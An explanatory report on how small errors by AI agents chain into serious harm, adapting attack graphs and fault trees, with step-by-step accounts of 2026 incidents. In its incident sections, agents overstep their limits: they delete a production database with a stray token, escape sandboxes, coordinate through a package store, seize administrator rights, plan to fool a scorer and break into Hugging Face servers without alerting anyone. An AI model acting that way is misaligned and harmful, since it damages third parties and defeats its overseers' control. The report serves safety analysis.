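# How small errors by AI agents chain into serious harm, and how to model it

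## Agents, kill chains, attack graphs and fault trees

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line, a database or an email account, and reading the results. Companies use agents to write software, maintain servers and handle records. Because the tools act on real systems, an agent's mistake can delete data, stop a service or send confidential files to the wrong people. Sometimes this happens without an attack or a harmful request, when an ordinary error combines with a tool that can do damage, a permission broader than the task needs and a missing safeguard.

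People who want to model error chains, the sequences of small errors that lead to serious harm, can borrow tools from the older fields of computer security and safety engineering, though these tools weren't designed for language models. Computer security has kill chains and attack graphs, which describe how an intruder gets from a first foothold to a goal. Safety engineering has fault trees and event trees, which engineers developed for missiles and nuclear reactors, where failures usually come from worn parts, bad maintenance and human mistakes. Both fields treat harm as the end of a path and have ways to find the paths, estimate how likely they are and decide where to block them.

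### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. An ordinary program, which engineers often call a harness, turns it into an agent. The harness sends the model the operator's instructions, the task and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to call a tool, such as one that runs a command. The harness checks the request against any rules the operator has set, runs the command, adds the output to the earlier text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, the run hits a limit on time or cost, or a person stops it. The run's trajectory is the full sequence of actions and the states they produce, which may have three steps or several hundred.

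How much harm a mistaken request can do depends largely on permissions. The harness acts with credentials, such as passwords and access keys, which determine what systems the agent can change. The scope of a task is the set of actions and resources the operator has authorised for it, and it is often narrower than the permissions. Suppose an operator asks an agent to clear old files from a test server and gives it an administrator's key that also opens the live customer database. The database is outside the task's scope but within the agent's permissions. If the agent enters the wrong server name, no technical control will stop it from deleting the customer records unless the operator has set up a checkpoint, where the run must pass a human or automatic check before it continues.

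Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only its context, the text that the harness sends it at each step. The context has a maximum length, and on a long run the output of earlier commands fills it up. Many harnesses then have the model summarise the earlier steps and replace the originals with the summary. This is usually harmless, but if the operator wrote at the start that one folder must stay untouched, and the summary leaves that out, the model plans its next steps without the instruction, even though nobody has withdrawn it.

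### The kill chain

The term "kill chain" comes from the US military, whose targeting doctrine breaks an attack on an enemy into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Three employees of the defence company Lockheed Martin, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), turned the idea round for people who defend computer networks. In their version the intruder has to work through the chain and the defender tries to break it. They were thinking of well-funded groups that go after the same organisation again and again, sometimes for years, and that antivirus software and routine patching could no longer keep out. Their chain has seven stages:

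1. **Reconnaissance.** The intruder researches and selects targets, for example by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. **Weaponization.** The intruder combines an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) with a program for remote access, and hides both in something like a PDF file.
3. **Delivery.** The file travels to the target, typically as an email attachment, through a website or on a USB stick.
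4. **Exploitation.** The intruder's code runs on the victim's machine, because of a software flaw or because a user fell for a trick.
5. **Installation.** The code sets up a back door, so that the intruder keeps access.
6. **Command and control.** The machine contacts a server that the intruder runs, which gives the intruder live control.
7. **Actions on objectives.** Only now can the intruder steal, alter or destroy data, or move on to other machines.

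Because each stage needs the ones before it, Hutchins and colleagues argued that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary." They illustrated this with a campaign of three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and, while studying the failed attempt, found an exploit for which no defence existed yet. In March the intruders repackaged the same exploit and delivered it by a new route. The earlier defences did not detect either change, but a mitigation further along the chain was in place. By June the defenders had protection at every stage from weaponization to command and control.

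The example shows that the claim rests on two arguments. The first is that the stages happen in a fixed order. The second is that intruders reuse their tools because tools are expensive, so what a defender learns from one attempt helps against the next. An agent that makes a mistake isn't planning a campaign or reusing tools to save money, so only the first argument could apply to it.

### Attack graphs

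A network usually has more than one way in, but a kill chain shows only one. An attack graph is meant to show them all. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing define it as a compact representation of every path through a system that ends with the intruder achieving their goal. Red teams, which attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses, used to draw these graphs by hand, which was slow and error-prone.

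*A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998) describes an influential early design for attack graphs. Each node represents a stage of an attack, defined by which machines the intruder has reached, with what level of access, and what has changed on them so far. Each edge represents a single action, usually by the intruder but sometimes by an "unwitting assistant", such as an employee who runs an infected program. Phillips and Swiler proposed generating the graph automatically from a library of known attack steps, a description of the network and a profile of the attacker's skills and equipment.

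Edges can carry weights, such as the probability that the action succeeds. If the steps are independent, the probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities along it. A path of three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 works 36% of the time, so it is more likely to succeed than a shorter path with steps of 0.7 and 0.4, which works 28% of the time. Replacing each probability p with −log p turns the products into sums, so the algorithms that find the shortest route on a road map can also find the likeliest attack. Phillips and Swiler suggested getting the probabilities from expert opinion, records of past attacks and experiments. They advised looking at all the near-best paths, not just the best one, because these sources give only estimates.

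Oleg Sheyner and colleagues gave the attack graph its formal definition in 2002, in work that Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. An attack graph is a tuple G = (S, τ, S₀, Sₛ), where

- S is a set of states of the system;
- τ ⊆ S × S is the transition relation, the set of pairs (s, s′) such that one action leads from s to s′;
- S₀ ⊆ S is the set of initial states;
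- Sₛ ⊆ S is the set of success states, in which the intruder has reached the goal. "Goal states" is another name for them.

An attack is then a finite sequence of states that begins in S₀, ends in Sₛ and moves only along pairs in τ.

Every action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which are the changes it makes. In the same work's small test network, an intruder outside the firewall wants full control of a machine that runs a database. The intruder first takes over a neighbouring machine through a flaw in its remote-login service, then uses a flaw in the database machine's file-transfer service to plant a file there. This file makes the database machine trust its neighbour, so the intruder can log in from the neighbour without a password. Finally, the intruder exploits a flaw in a local program to gain full control. The trust is an effect of planting the file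 and a precondition of logging in without a password. Legitimate users also log in from trusted machines every day, and the login is a step of an attack here only because it leads to the intruder gaining full control.

To build the graph, Sheyner and colleagues used a model checker, a program that explores every state of a formal model. It finds all states the intruder can reach from the start and keeps only those that can lead to an unsafe state. They proved that the resulting graph contains every attack the model allows and no states irrelevant to an attack. The proof covers only the model, so if the analyst left out a flaw or connection in the real network, the graph lacks it too.

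Each node in these graphs is a snapshot of the entire system, so the graphs can be enormous. A network described by twenty yes-or-no facts has 2²⁰ possible states, a little over a million, though an intruder may be able to reach only some of them. A more compact kind of graph has one node per fact and one per action, so twenty facts take twenty nodes, plus the nodes for the actions. Arrows run from the preconditions to the action and from the action to its effects. An action becomes possible once all its preconditions hold, and a fact becomes true once any action that produces it has happened.

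A graph of preconditions and effects works well as long as facts stay true once they become true, because it can't easily represent an action that undoes an earlier one. That assumption is often reasonable for intruders, since someone who has learned a password seldom forgets it. A graph of whole states is safer when things get deleted, restored and deleted again.

### Fault trees and event trees

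A fault tree starts with the harm and works back to its causes. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), published by the US nuclear regulator, explains the procedure. The analyst writes one undesired event at the top, puts its immediate causes underneath, then the causes of those, and stops at events that need no further explanation or for which failure data exist. Gates connect the levels. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs, while the event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it do.

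The handbook's simplest example is a water supply. Water flows from a reservoir through one valve and then through two pumps side by side to a reactor, and either pump alone is enough. The undesired event T is "no flow of water to reactor". Let C be "the valve fails closed", and let A and B be the failures of the two pumps. With + for OR and · for AND,

T = C + A·B.

The water stops if the valve closes (C) or if both pumps fail (A and B). A minimal cut set is a set of failures or conditions that together are enough to cause the harm, none of which can be left out. Here the minimal cut sets are {C} and {A, B}. The set {A, C} would also stop the water, but it is not minimal because C is enough on its own.

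In a system this small, anyone can read the cut sets off a sketch. In a large one, the same failure appears in many branches, and the analyst needs algebra. A clumsier tree for the same water supply might give T = (A + B + C)·(C + A·B). Multiplying out yields A·C, A·B, B·C, C and A·B·C, some of them more than once. Every term that contains a smaller term is redundant, and removing the redundant terms and duplicates leaves C + A·B. Ruling out the harm requires preventing at least one event in every minimal cut set, so even perfectly reliable pumps would not protect the supply from a valve failure.

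A fault tree can include events in which nothing breaks. In their handbook, Vesely and colleagues distinguish failures, where a component does not do what it should, from the wider class of faults. Their example is a drawbridge that works as built but opens at the wrong moment because its attendant gave the command too early. An agent's tools are often in the same position, as when a delete command works correctly but the agent should not have issued it. Vesely and colleagues also warn that a fault tree never gives a complete picture, because it covers one undesired event and only the causes that the analyst found credible.

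If the probability of each individual failure is known, the tree can be used to calculate the probability that the whole system fails. When failures are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its members. For example, suppose each pump fails on one occasion in 100 and the valve fails on one in 10,000. Both pumps then fail together on one occasion in 10,000, and the supply fails on about two in 10,000.

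Independence is a strong assumption, and it usually breaks down through what engineers call common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together because they share a cause. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of two pumps that both fail because of incorrect maintenance. Suppose one in ten failures of each pump comes from a maintenance error that disables both. Each pump is as reliable as before, but the two now fail together about eleven times in 10,000 instead of once. With agents, the shared cause might be a credential that several of them use, or a single language model that both does the work and reviews it.

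An event tree works forward from a first failure, called the initiating event, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. Suppose a reactor's normal cooling stops. The first branch is whether the backup water supply delivers. If it does not, the next is whether the operators restore the flow by hand in time. Each path ends in a safe or damaging outcome, and its probability is again a product, provided that the figure at each branch takes account of what has already gone wrong. Engineers use the two kinds of tree together. As the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains, fault trees supply the probabilities that safety components work, and event trees use these at their branches. In the water example, the fault tree gives the backup supply a failure probability of two in 10,000. If the operators then fail one time in ten, the damaging path has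 a probability of two in 100,000 each time the normal cooling stops.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Engineers wanted to calculate the chance of disaster from small mistakes long before they could. Bartel recounts that in 1953 the statistics director at Hanford, where General Electric ran reactors that made plutonium for weapons, described disaster as the end of a "chain of events" made up of small malfunctions and errors. The plan was to examine each event separately and combine the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, the failure data did not suit the method, and none of its statisticians or engineers knew both the statistics and the reactors. In the 1960s a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident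 at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. The Commission found this impossibly optimistic and attributed the large error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents.

Fault trees, which engineers had used in the Minuteman missile programme, offered a better method. In 1972 the Commission launched a new study under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. More than fifty people worked on it, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex system.

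A review committee under the physicist Hal Lewis reported in 1978 that the study had made reactor safety more rational and had laid out many accident sequences well. It also found that the study had understated its uncertainties and had not dealt properly with fires, earthquakes and human error, and that its summary claimed too much. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant, a type of accident that the study had ranked as much more important than people had thought. A faulty maintenance procedure had disabled the auxiliary pumps, and the control panel showed an open relief valve as closed. Robert Budnitz, who sat on the Lewis committee and admires the study, said decades later that it had missed no important accident sequence and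 that its frequencies were "more or less right". The committee had also praised the study's accident sequences, but had objected to the confidence placed in its numbers.

### Without an attacker

None of these tools suits agent errors without modification. Phillips and Swiler rejected fault trees and event trees for computer networks because they cannot represent repeated attempts, time dependence or cycles. Agents retry failed commands and return to earlier steps all the time. Jackson and colleagues raise the more basic problem that classical methods assume analysts can list in advance the ways a system fails, whereas a language model in an open-ended setting can fail in ways that hide the error in its output.

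Attack graphs can handle retries and loops, but they assume an attacker. The goal states are the attacker's goals, the attacker's profile helps to set the weights on the edges, and the most likely path matters because a clever attacker would look for it. An agent that deletes the wrong database was only trying to finish its task. Some of what is needed to model such an agent already exists in the examples of the unwitting assistant, the everyday login and the drawbridge that opens on a bad command. Do the rest of these tools still work when there is no attacker, only an agent that makes mistakes?

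## What counts as a benign error and as a catastrophe

To draw an attack graph of how an agent's errors lead to harm without an attacker, researchers first have to decide which of the agent's steps count as errors and which end states count as harm. They disagree on both. For example, some use "loss of control" for an agent that cancels a meeting without permission, while others use it for human extinction.

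A benign error is a mistaken step that an agent takes while pursuing a legitimate task, with no attacker or harmful instruction involved. "Benign" refers to these circumstances, not to the result. The error may destroy a database, or it may do no harm if a safeguard stops it.

### Misuse, injection, hidden goals and plain failure

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a safety feature of the company's coding agent, gives an example adapted from an internal incident log. A user told the agent "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. With small changes to the story, the same deletion would not be a benign error:

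- It would be misuse if the user had asked the agent to sabotage a colleague's job.
- It would be prompt injection if an attacker had planted the instruction in a file that the agent read.
- It would be the pursuit of a hidden goal if the agent had deleted the job to free computing time for a purpose of its own.

And if the agent had found no matching job and given up, the task would have failed but nobody would have lost anything.

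Anthropic's remedy is to block the action whatever its cause. The cause matters more to someone estimating how likely the deletion is, because only an attack is aimed at damage. Anthropic also divides benign errors (this report's term) into two kinds. In "overeager behavior" the agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve of. In an "honest mistake" it misjudges what an action will affect, for example by assuming a shared resource is a test copy.

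Other researchers use different terms for the same events. Suppose a user asks an agent to request $30 from someone and the agent sends $30 instead. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) classes this as misalignment, along with unjustified interpretations of vague requests. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, would call it a mistake, because they use "misalignment" only when an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, would probably call it a malfunction. They reserve "misalignment" for an agent that works reliably, receives only benign input and still does something harmful. A reported rate of "misalignment" may therefore include slips, deliberate violations or both.

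### Rival definitions

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, study agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They set four conditions for what they call unintended behavior:

1. It deviates from what the user wanted, as far as one can infer this from the instruction.
2. It arises from a benign instruction in a benign environment.
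3. It is unsafe, meaning that it breaks a safety constraint that someone stated or could reasonably expect.
4. It is not a general mistake. The agent works deliberately towards the harmful result, typically because it has misread the request.

The last condition excludes an agent that means to keep a file but clicks Delete instead of Save. To identify such mistakes, Jones and colleagues read the agent's written reasoning, which they admit is an imperfect guide to how the model reached its decision. One of the agents they tested, OpenAI's Operator, doesn't output its reasoning, so they could judge it only from its actions and the screen.

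A second group of definitions leaves intent out and asks whether the agent had permission. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, call an action *op* overeager if

op ∉ A and (W(op) ≠ ∅ or R(op) ∩ R_sensitive ≠ ∅),

where A is the set of actions that the user's prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly, W(op) is what the action changes, R(op) is what it reads, and R_sensitive is a list of sensitive places, such as the folder that holds login keys. In their main example, a user casually asks for a tidy-up of a folder with five files. Two are trash. One is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of a live system's passwords. An agent that deletes all five has done the tidying and has also destroyed the passwords.

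Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, are stricter about effects. They count a run as loss of control only if, at some step, the agent takes an action that the operator has not authorised in that state, the action changes something an outsider could observe, and no safeguard interrupts the change. Thinking about a forbidden action doesn't count, nor does a blocked attempt. A run that fails but stays within its limits is a "non-material failure". Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, likewise ignores intent but records blocked attempts separately. This is useful because it distinguishes an agent that repeatedly tries and fails from one that never tries, even though neither has done damage.

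These definitions disagree about how to classify an agent reading data without authorisation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an agent that looks through a user's bank activity to help with a trip budget, although the task never authorised it to. The paper calls this "data overreach". It would be overeager under the formula above if bank records were on the sensitive list. Under Ying and colleagues' definition, it would be loss of control only if it changed something observable. The simplest way to represent the reading in an error graph is as a step that leaves the agent holding the data, which is a precondition for leaking it.

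*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines "harmful success" as a run that passes a test for the task and also triggers a test for a particular harm. For example, a user asks for a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same content twice. The agent prevents duplication by emptying the source file. The merged file is correct, so the user has little reason to look for the loss. The definition excludes runs in which the agent causes harm but fails at its task.

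### Four hard cases

The table applies the definitions to four cases, assuming that real harm follows in each.

| Case | Jones and colleagues: unintended behavior? | Ying and colleagues and Bouke: out of scope? | Chen, Wei and colleagues: harmful success? | Shah and colleagues: which risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slip wipes a disk | No | Yes, if the disk was outside the scope | Only if the task still succeeds | Mistake |
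| The agent infers a permission that nobody gave | Yes | Yes | Only if the task succeeds | Mistake, if it believed it had permission |
| The agent knows a step is out of scope and takes it to finish a legitimate task | Yes | Yes | Only if the task succeeds | Misalignment |
| Individually correct steps are harmful together | Yes | No, if the operator authorised every step | Only if the task succeeds | Mistake |

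Error chains, as the term is used here, can include all four.

An agent slips when it plans the right action but carries out a different one. For example, a user asks it to erase a USB stick, and it plans to do so but types the name of the main disk. Jones and colleagues leave slips out because they expect more capable models to make fewer of them, and they want to measure a problem that capability alone won't solve. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it doesn't suit a model of damage, since the disk is erased whatever the agent intended. Slips can also become rarer per step without becoming rare per run. If an agent slips once in 10,000 steps, about 3% of 300-step runs contain a slip.

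**Inferred permission.** Whether an agent that infers permission has made an error depends on the scope of its task, which users seldom write down. Qu and colleagues accept implicit permission. Anthropic instructs its automatic checker to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not permit a mass deletion. The same run can be an error under one rule and acceptable under the other, which makes error rates from different studies hard to compare. Stating the scope also changes the agent's behaviour. When Qu and colleagues removed the explicit statement of scope from otherwise identical prompts, the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped rose from 0% to 17.1%.

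**Correct steps that are harmful together.** Jones and colleagues report a run in which a user had drafted a reminder to students who had not paid their tuition. The user asked the agent to add those students' addresses and include any supporting finance documents. The agent did both, and the attached document listed the payment status of every student. Adding the addresses and attaching a finance document to a draft were each fine, but together they disclosed private records. A definition based on a single unauthorised step will miss this case unless the operator has a rule about which documents may go to whom. An error graph can represent it easily because each step, like the everyday login in Sheyner's network, is an ordinary action whose effect is a precondition of the harm.

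Jones and colleagues explicitly include sequences of harmless-looking steps, but this fits poorly with their requirement that the agent deliberately work towards the harmful result. In the tuition case, the agent need not have aimed at a disclosure.

Sources disagree about whether an agent that knowingly oversteps a limit is misaligned. Under Shah and colleagues' definition it is, even if it doesn't try to hide what it does. *The Shadow Self* gives a similar example, in which an agent that summarises patient records for a busy hospital proposes sending them to an outside service because that would be faster. Anthropic instead draws the line at an agent that pursues a goal of its own. By that standard, an agent that oversteps to finish the user's task would be overeager rather than misaligned, whether or not it recognised the limit.

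The best reason to exclude knowing steps is that they don't behave like accidents. An agent that types the wrong disk name and is blocked will probably notice the error. One that has decided to get past a limit may look for another route, like the intruder in an ordinary attack graph. The case for including knowing steps is that the task is legitimate, nobody has attacked the agent, and the harm needs the same tools and permissions as an innocent error would. It is also hard to establish what an agent knew, and leaving these cases out would remove a good part of the evidence. In one of the largest incidents that Bouke reviews, which involved the AI model host Hugging Face, investigators concluded that the agents "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope".

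On balance it seems better to include steps an agent takes knowingly and label them separately. They may follow the same paths through the graph as slips, but a probability estimated from slips may not hold for an agent that is trying to get round a safeguard.

### Local loss and catastrophe

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) separates actual from potential harm and grades actual harm as an AI incident, a serious AI incident or an AI disaster. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades events on a numerical scale by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to stop once it is under way. "Deviation" is harm that is fairly easy to contain, "bounded loss of control" is great damage that people can contain with difficulty, and "strict loss of control" is permanent harm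 on the largest scale, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted value of a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which used it to decide whether a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event. It is a rough marker at best. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. They also use the same cost estimate for severity and for persistence, so their graph can't distinguish a huge loss that ends quickly from a smaller one that nobody can stop.

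Persistence is also different from irreversibility. If an agent wipes a company's only copy of its records, someone can stop it at once and prevent further harm, but the records are gone. Stix and colleagues use a similar event, a coding agent that wiped a production database, to show how broad the term "loss of control" can be. The event would qualify under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", but not under the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control.

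For error chains, a catastrophe is best defined by three conditions that must all hold:

- **Scale.** The harm is at least a national-level event, with many deaths or losses in the billions of dollars.
- **Irreversibility.** People can't undo most of it, or can do so only over many years.
- **Spread.** It reaches far beyond the organisation that ran the agent, to people and systems that had no part in the task.

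If an agent destroys a firm's records and the firm goes bankrupt, the loss is serious but local, even if the firm was worth $2 billion. A fault that stops card payments across a country for an afternoon is widespread and may be expensive, but people can mostly repair the damage. An error that disables the power grid for weeks in winter and kills thousands of people meets all three conditions.

Existing scenarios barely cover the range between a benign error and a catastrophe. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found only 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough for a cost estimate. The least costly came to about $30 billion, more than twenty times their threshold, and four of the twelve ended in human extinction.

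Researchers also disagree about whether mistakes can cause a catastrophe. Shah and colleagues set the threshold at harm to humanity as a whole and expect mistakes to cause it much less often than misuse or misalignment, because testing and other ordinary safety engineering work well when there is no adversary. But they define a mistake as a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, which may not cover a chain of small errors over several hundred steps. Stix and colleagues think a malfunction without misalignment could set off a loss of control if society has already given AI systems enough access and authority.

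## Recorded incidents, step by step

Published accounts of two incidents from 2026 are detailed enough to reconstruct them step by step. In April, a coding agent deleted a small company's live database in nine seconds. Between May and July, agents that OpenAI was training and testing gained access to the internet and then to the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In both incidents, nobody had attacked the agents or asked them to touch the systems they damaged.

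### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to run their reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the deletion about 30 hours afterwards. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gave Railway's version once the company had recovered the data. Put together, the two accounts give the following sequence, which the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates to 24 April:

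1. The agent, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 working through the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.
2. It ran into credentials that did not match. Instead of asking anyone, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk at Railway.
3. It needed an access token for this, so it went looking and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it opened everything in the company's Railway account.
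4. The agent sent Railway a single delete command. Railway's servers accepted the token and ran the command at once, without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production data, meaning the live records of PocketOS's customers. The backups disappeared from Railway's control panel as well.

The agent's first error was deciding to fix a login problem by deleting something. It is less clear why the agent then hit live data. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the staging and live environments shared the volume. It is safer to treat this explanation, which Crane calls a confession, as a plausible story, because the model wrote it after the event with the outcome in its view, and neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reproduces the record of what the agent read and did before it sent the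 command.

The model also quoted one of its instructions, a rule against destructive commands in git, which tracks versions of code. Deleting a disk at a hosting company isn't a git command, so the rule's wording didn't cover it. A person would have understood what the rule was for, but a safeguard is weak if it depends on the model extending a written rule to a new case. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

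The two accounts disagree about whether customers can restrict Railway's tokens at all. Crane says they can't. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment, and says PocketOS had the broadest kind because Railway's set-up process made it the easiest to get. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens limit where a program can act, while Crane also wanted to limit what it can do there. As Abdelwahab describes them, even a token limited to the production environment might have allowed a program both to change a domain and to delete a disk.

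The most obvious missing safeguard was a delay on deletions made through the API, the interface that programs use. These took effect immediately, although anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since extended the delay to the API and to the backups.

For about two days the loss looked permanent. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning people came to collect their rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings, so Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. On Sunday Crane wrote that the data was back, and Railway's chief executive later confirmed that the restoration took 30 minutes once the two had connected, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's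 entire database*. The incident disrupted PocketOS and its customers for a weekend, and much of that disruption happened because it took so long to find out that a good copy existed.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

The second incident began on 8 May, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive links it could not open. According to OpenAI's technical report, nobody had meant the task to be impossible. OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to control what an agent can reach. Agents in the sandboxes could install software from an internal package store, and many used the same credential for it. The agent in training kept looking for a way to complete its task, and it tried and failed to reach the internet through the package store, leaving a file there in the process.

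Four days later another agent was missing a file and left a note in the store on purpose: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents discovered that they could do the same, and the store became a message board. The shared credential already let them write there, so they did not have to break into anything. By 26 May agents had also found a software flaw that let them reach the internet through the store. A month later they had administrator rights over the store.

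OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The responders traced it to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked out the package store, and the responders then discovered that agents had taken administrator control. The responders rebuilt the store, blocked the flaws they knew about and let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

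ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to capture a "flag", a secret string of text. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI left out its product safeguards and let some agents run for days. The new round involved tens of thousands of agents. One found that it could create folders in the rebuilt store. Seven hours later, having concluded that its task was impossible, it used a folder name to ask other agents for help.

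Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research conducted an independent investigation of what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents joined the new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there had never been solved by any model.

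The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted the flags and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. So they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Some thought they might find clues on Hugging Face, which hosts datasets as well as models. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet. The next day the agents broke in. About 700 of them took part in the attack, including more than 90% of those active on the board at the time.

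The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets. OpenAI did not stop the attack. Most of the leading agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because some outside process killed them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. OpenAI first found evidence that its own agents might be responsible on 20 July. It then shut down ExploitGym, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the compromised systems. By 25 July it had also stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

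The PocketOS agent seems to have misjudged what it was deleting, but many of these agents knew they were overstepping. Wijk and colleagues quote one that noted this in its reasoning, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. The chain started with ordinary human mistakes: missing files, unsolvable tasks, a credential that too many agents shared, and a network that was supposed to be isolated but wasn't.

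Training had also made the agents more persistent in the wrong way. OpenAI describes an agent that had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent gained administrator rights on the machine, changed the timestamp and earned a training reward. OpenAI's review found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model. In the ExploitGym tests, agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board. An analyst who took the agents' early behaviour as typical would therefore have underestimated the later risk.

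The two reports differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises the search for ready-made solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think that most agents wanted information about the scorer. Their account of motives is less certain than their counts of agents and messages, because it rests on a classification of 100 agents that they had no time to check carefully. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read some 1,300 very long transcripts. The same model powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

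OpenAI argues that its normal safeguards would have helped. In its later experiments, agents were far less likely to break into out-of-scope systems when they ran with the instructions and harness from its products. It also believes its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them about its own products after it knew what to look for. Its staff had also received alerts in June and early July, so detection alone would not have been enough.

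### Replit, an Australian portal and a failed abort

One of the 22 agent incidents Bouke audited is the deletion of a production database in July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS incident. Bouke's table does not name the company, but the date and description fit the coding agent of Replit, a service for building and hosting software. The agent carried on instead of stopping. Bouke classes the route to the deletion as prohibited and attributes the damage to permissions on a live system.

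On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent under evaluation got into an Australian government website. Bouke describes the site as a government statistics portal, while press reports call it a Medicare portal (Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme). The cybersecurity news outlet The Record reported doubts about whether the agent had really hacked it, but Bouke counts the event as an effect outside the agent's scope and lists open network access, a credential and permissions among the causes. OpenAI detected the event on 11 August, nearly eight weeks later, and the public learned of it on 24 September. It is unknown whether the agent could have finished its task legitimately.

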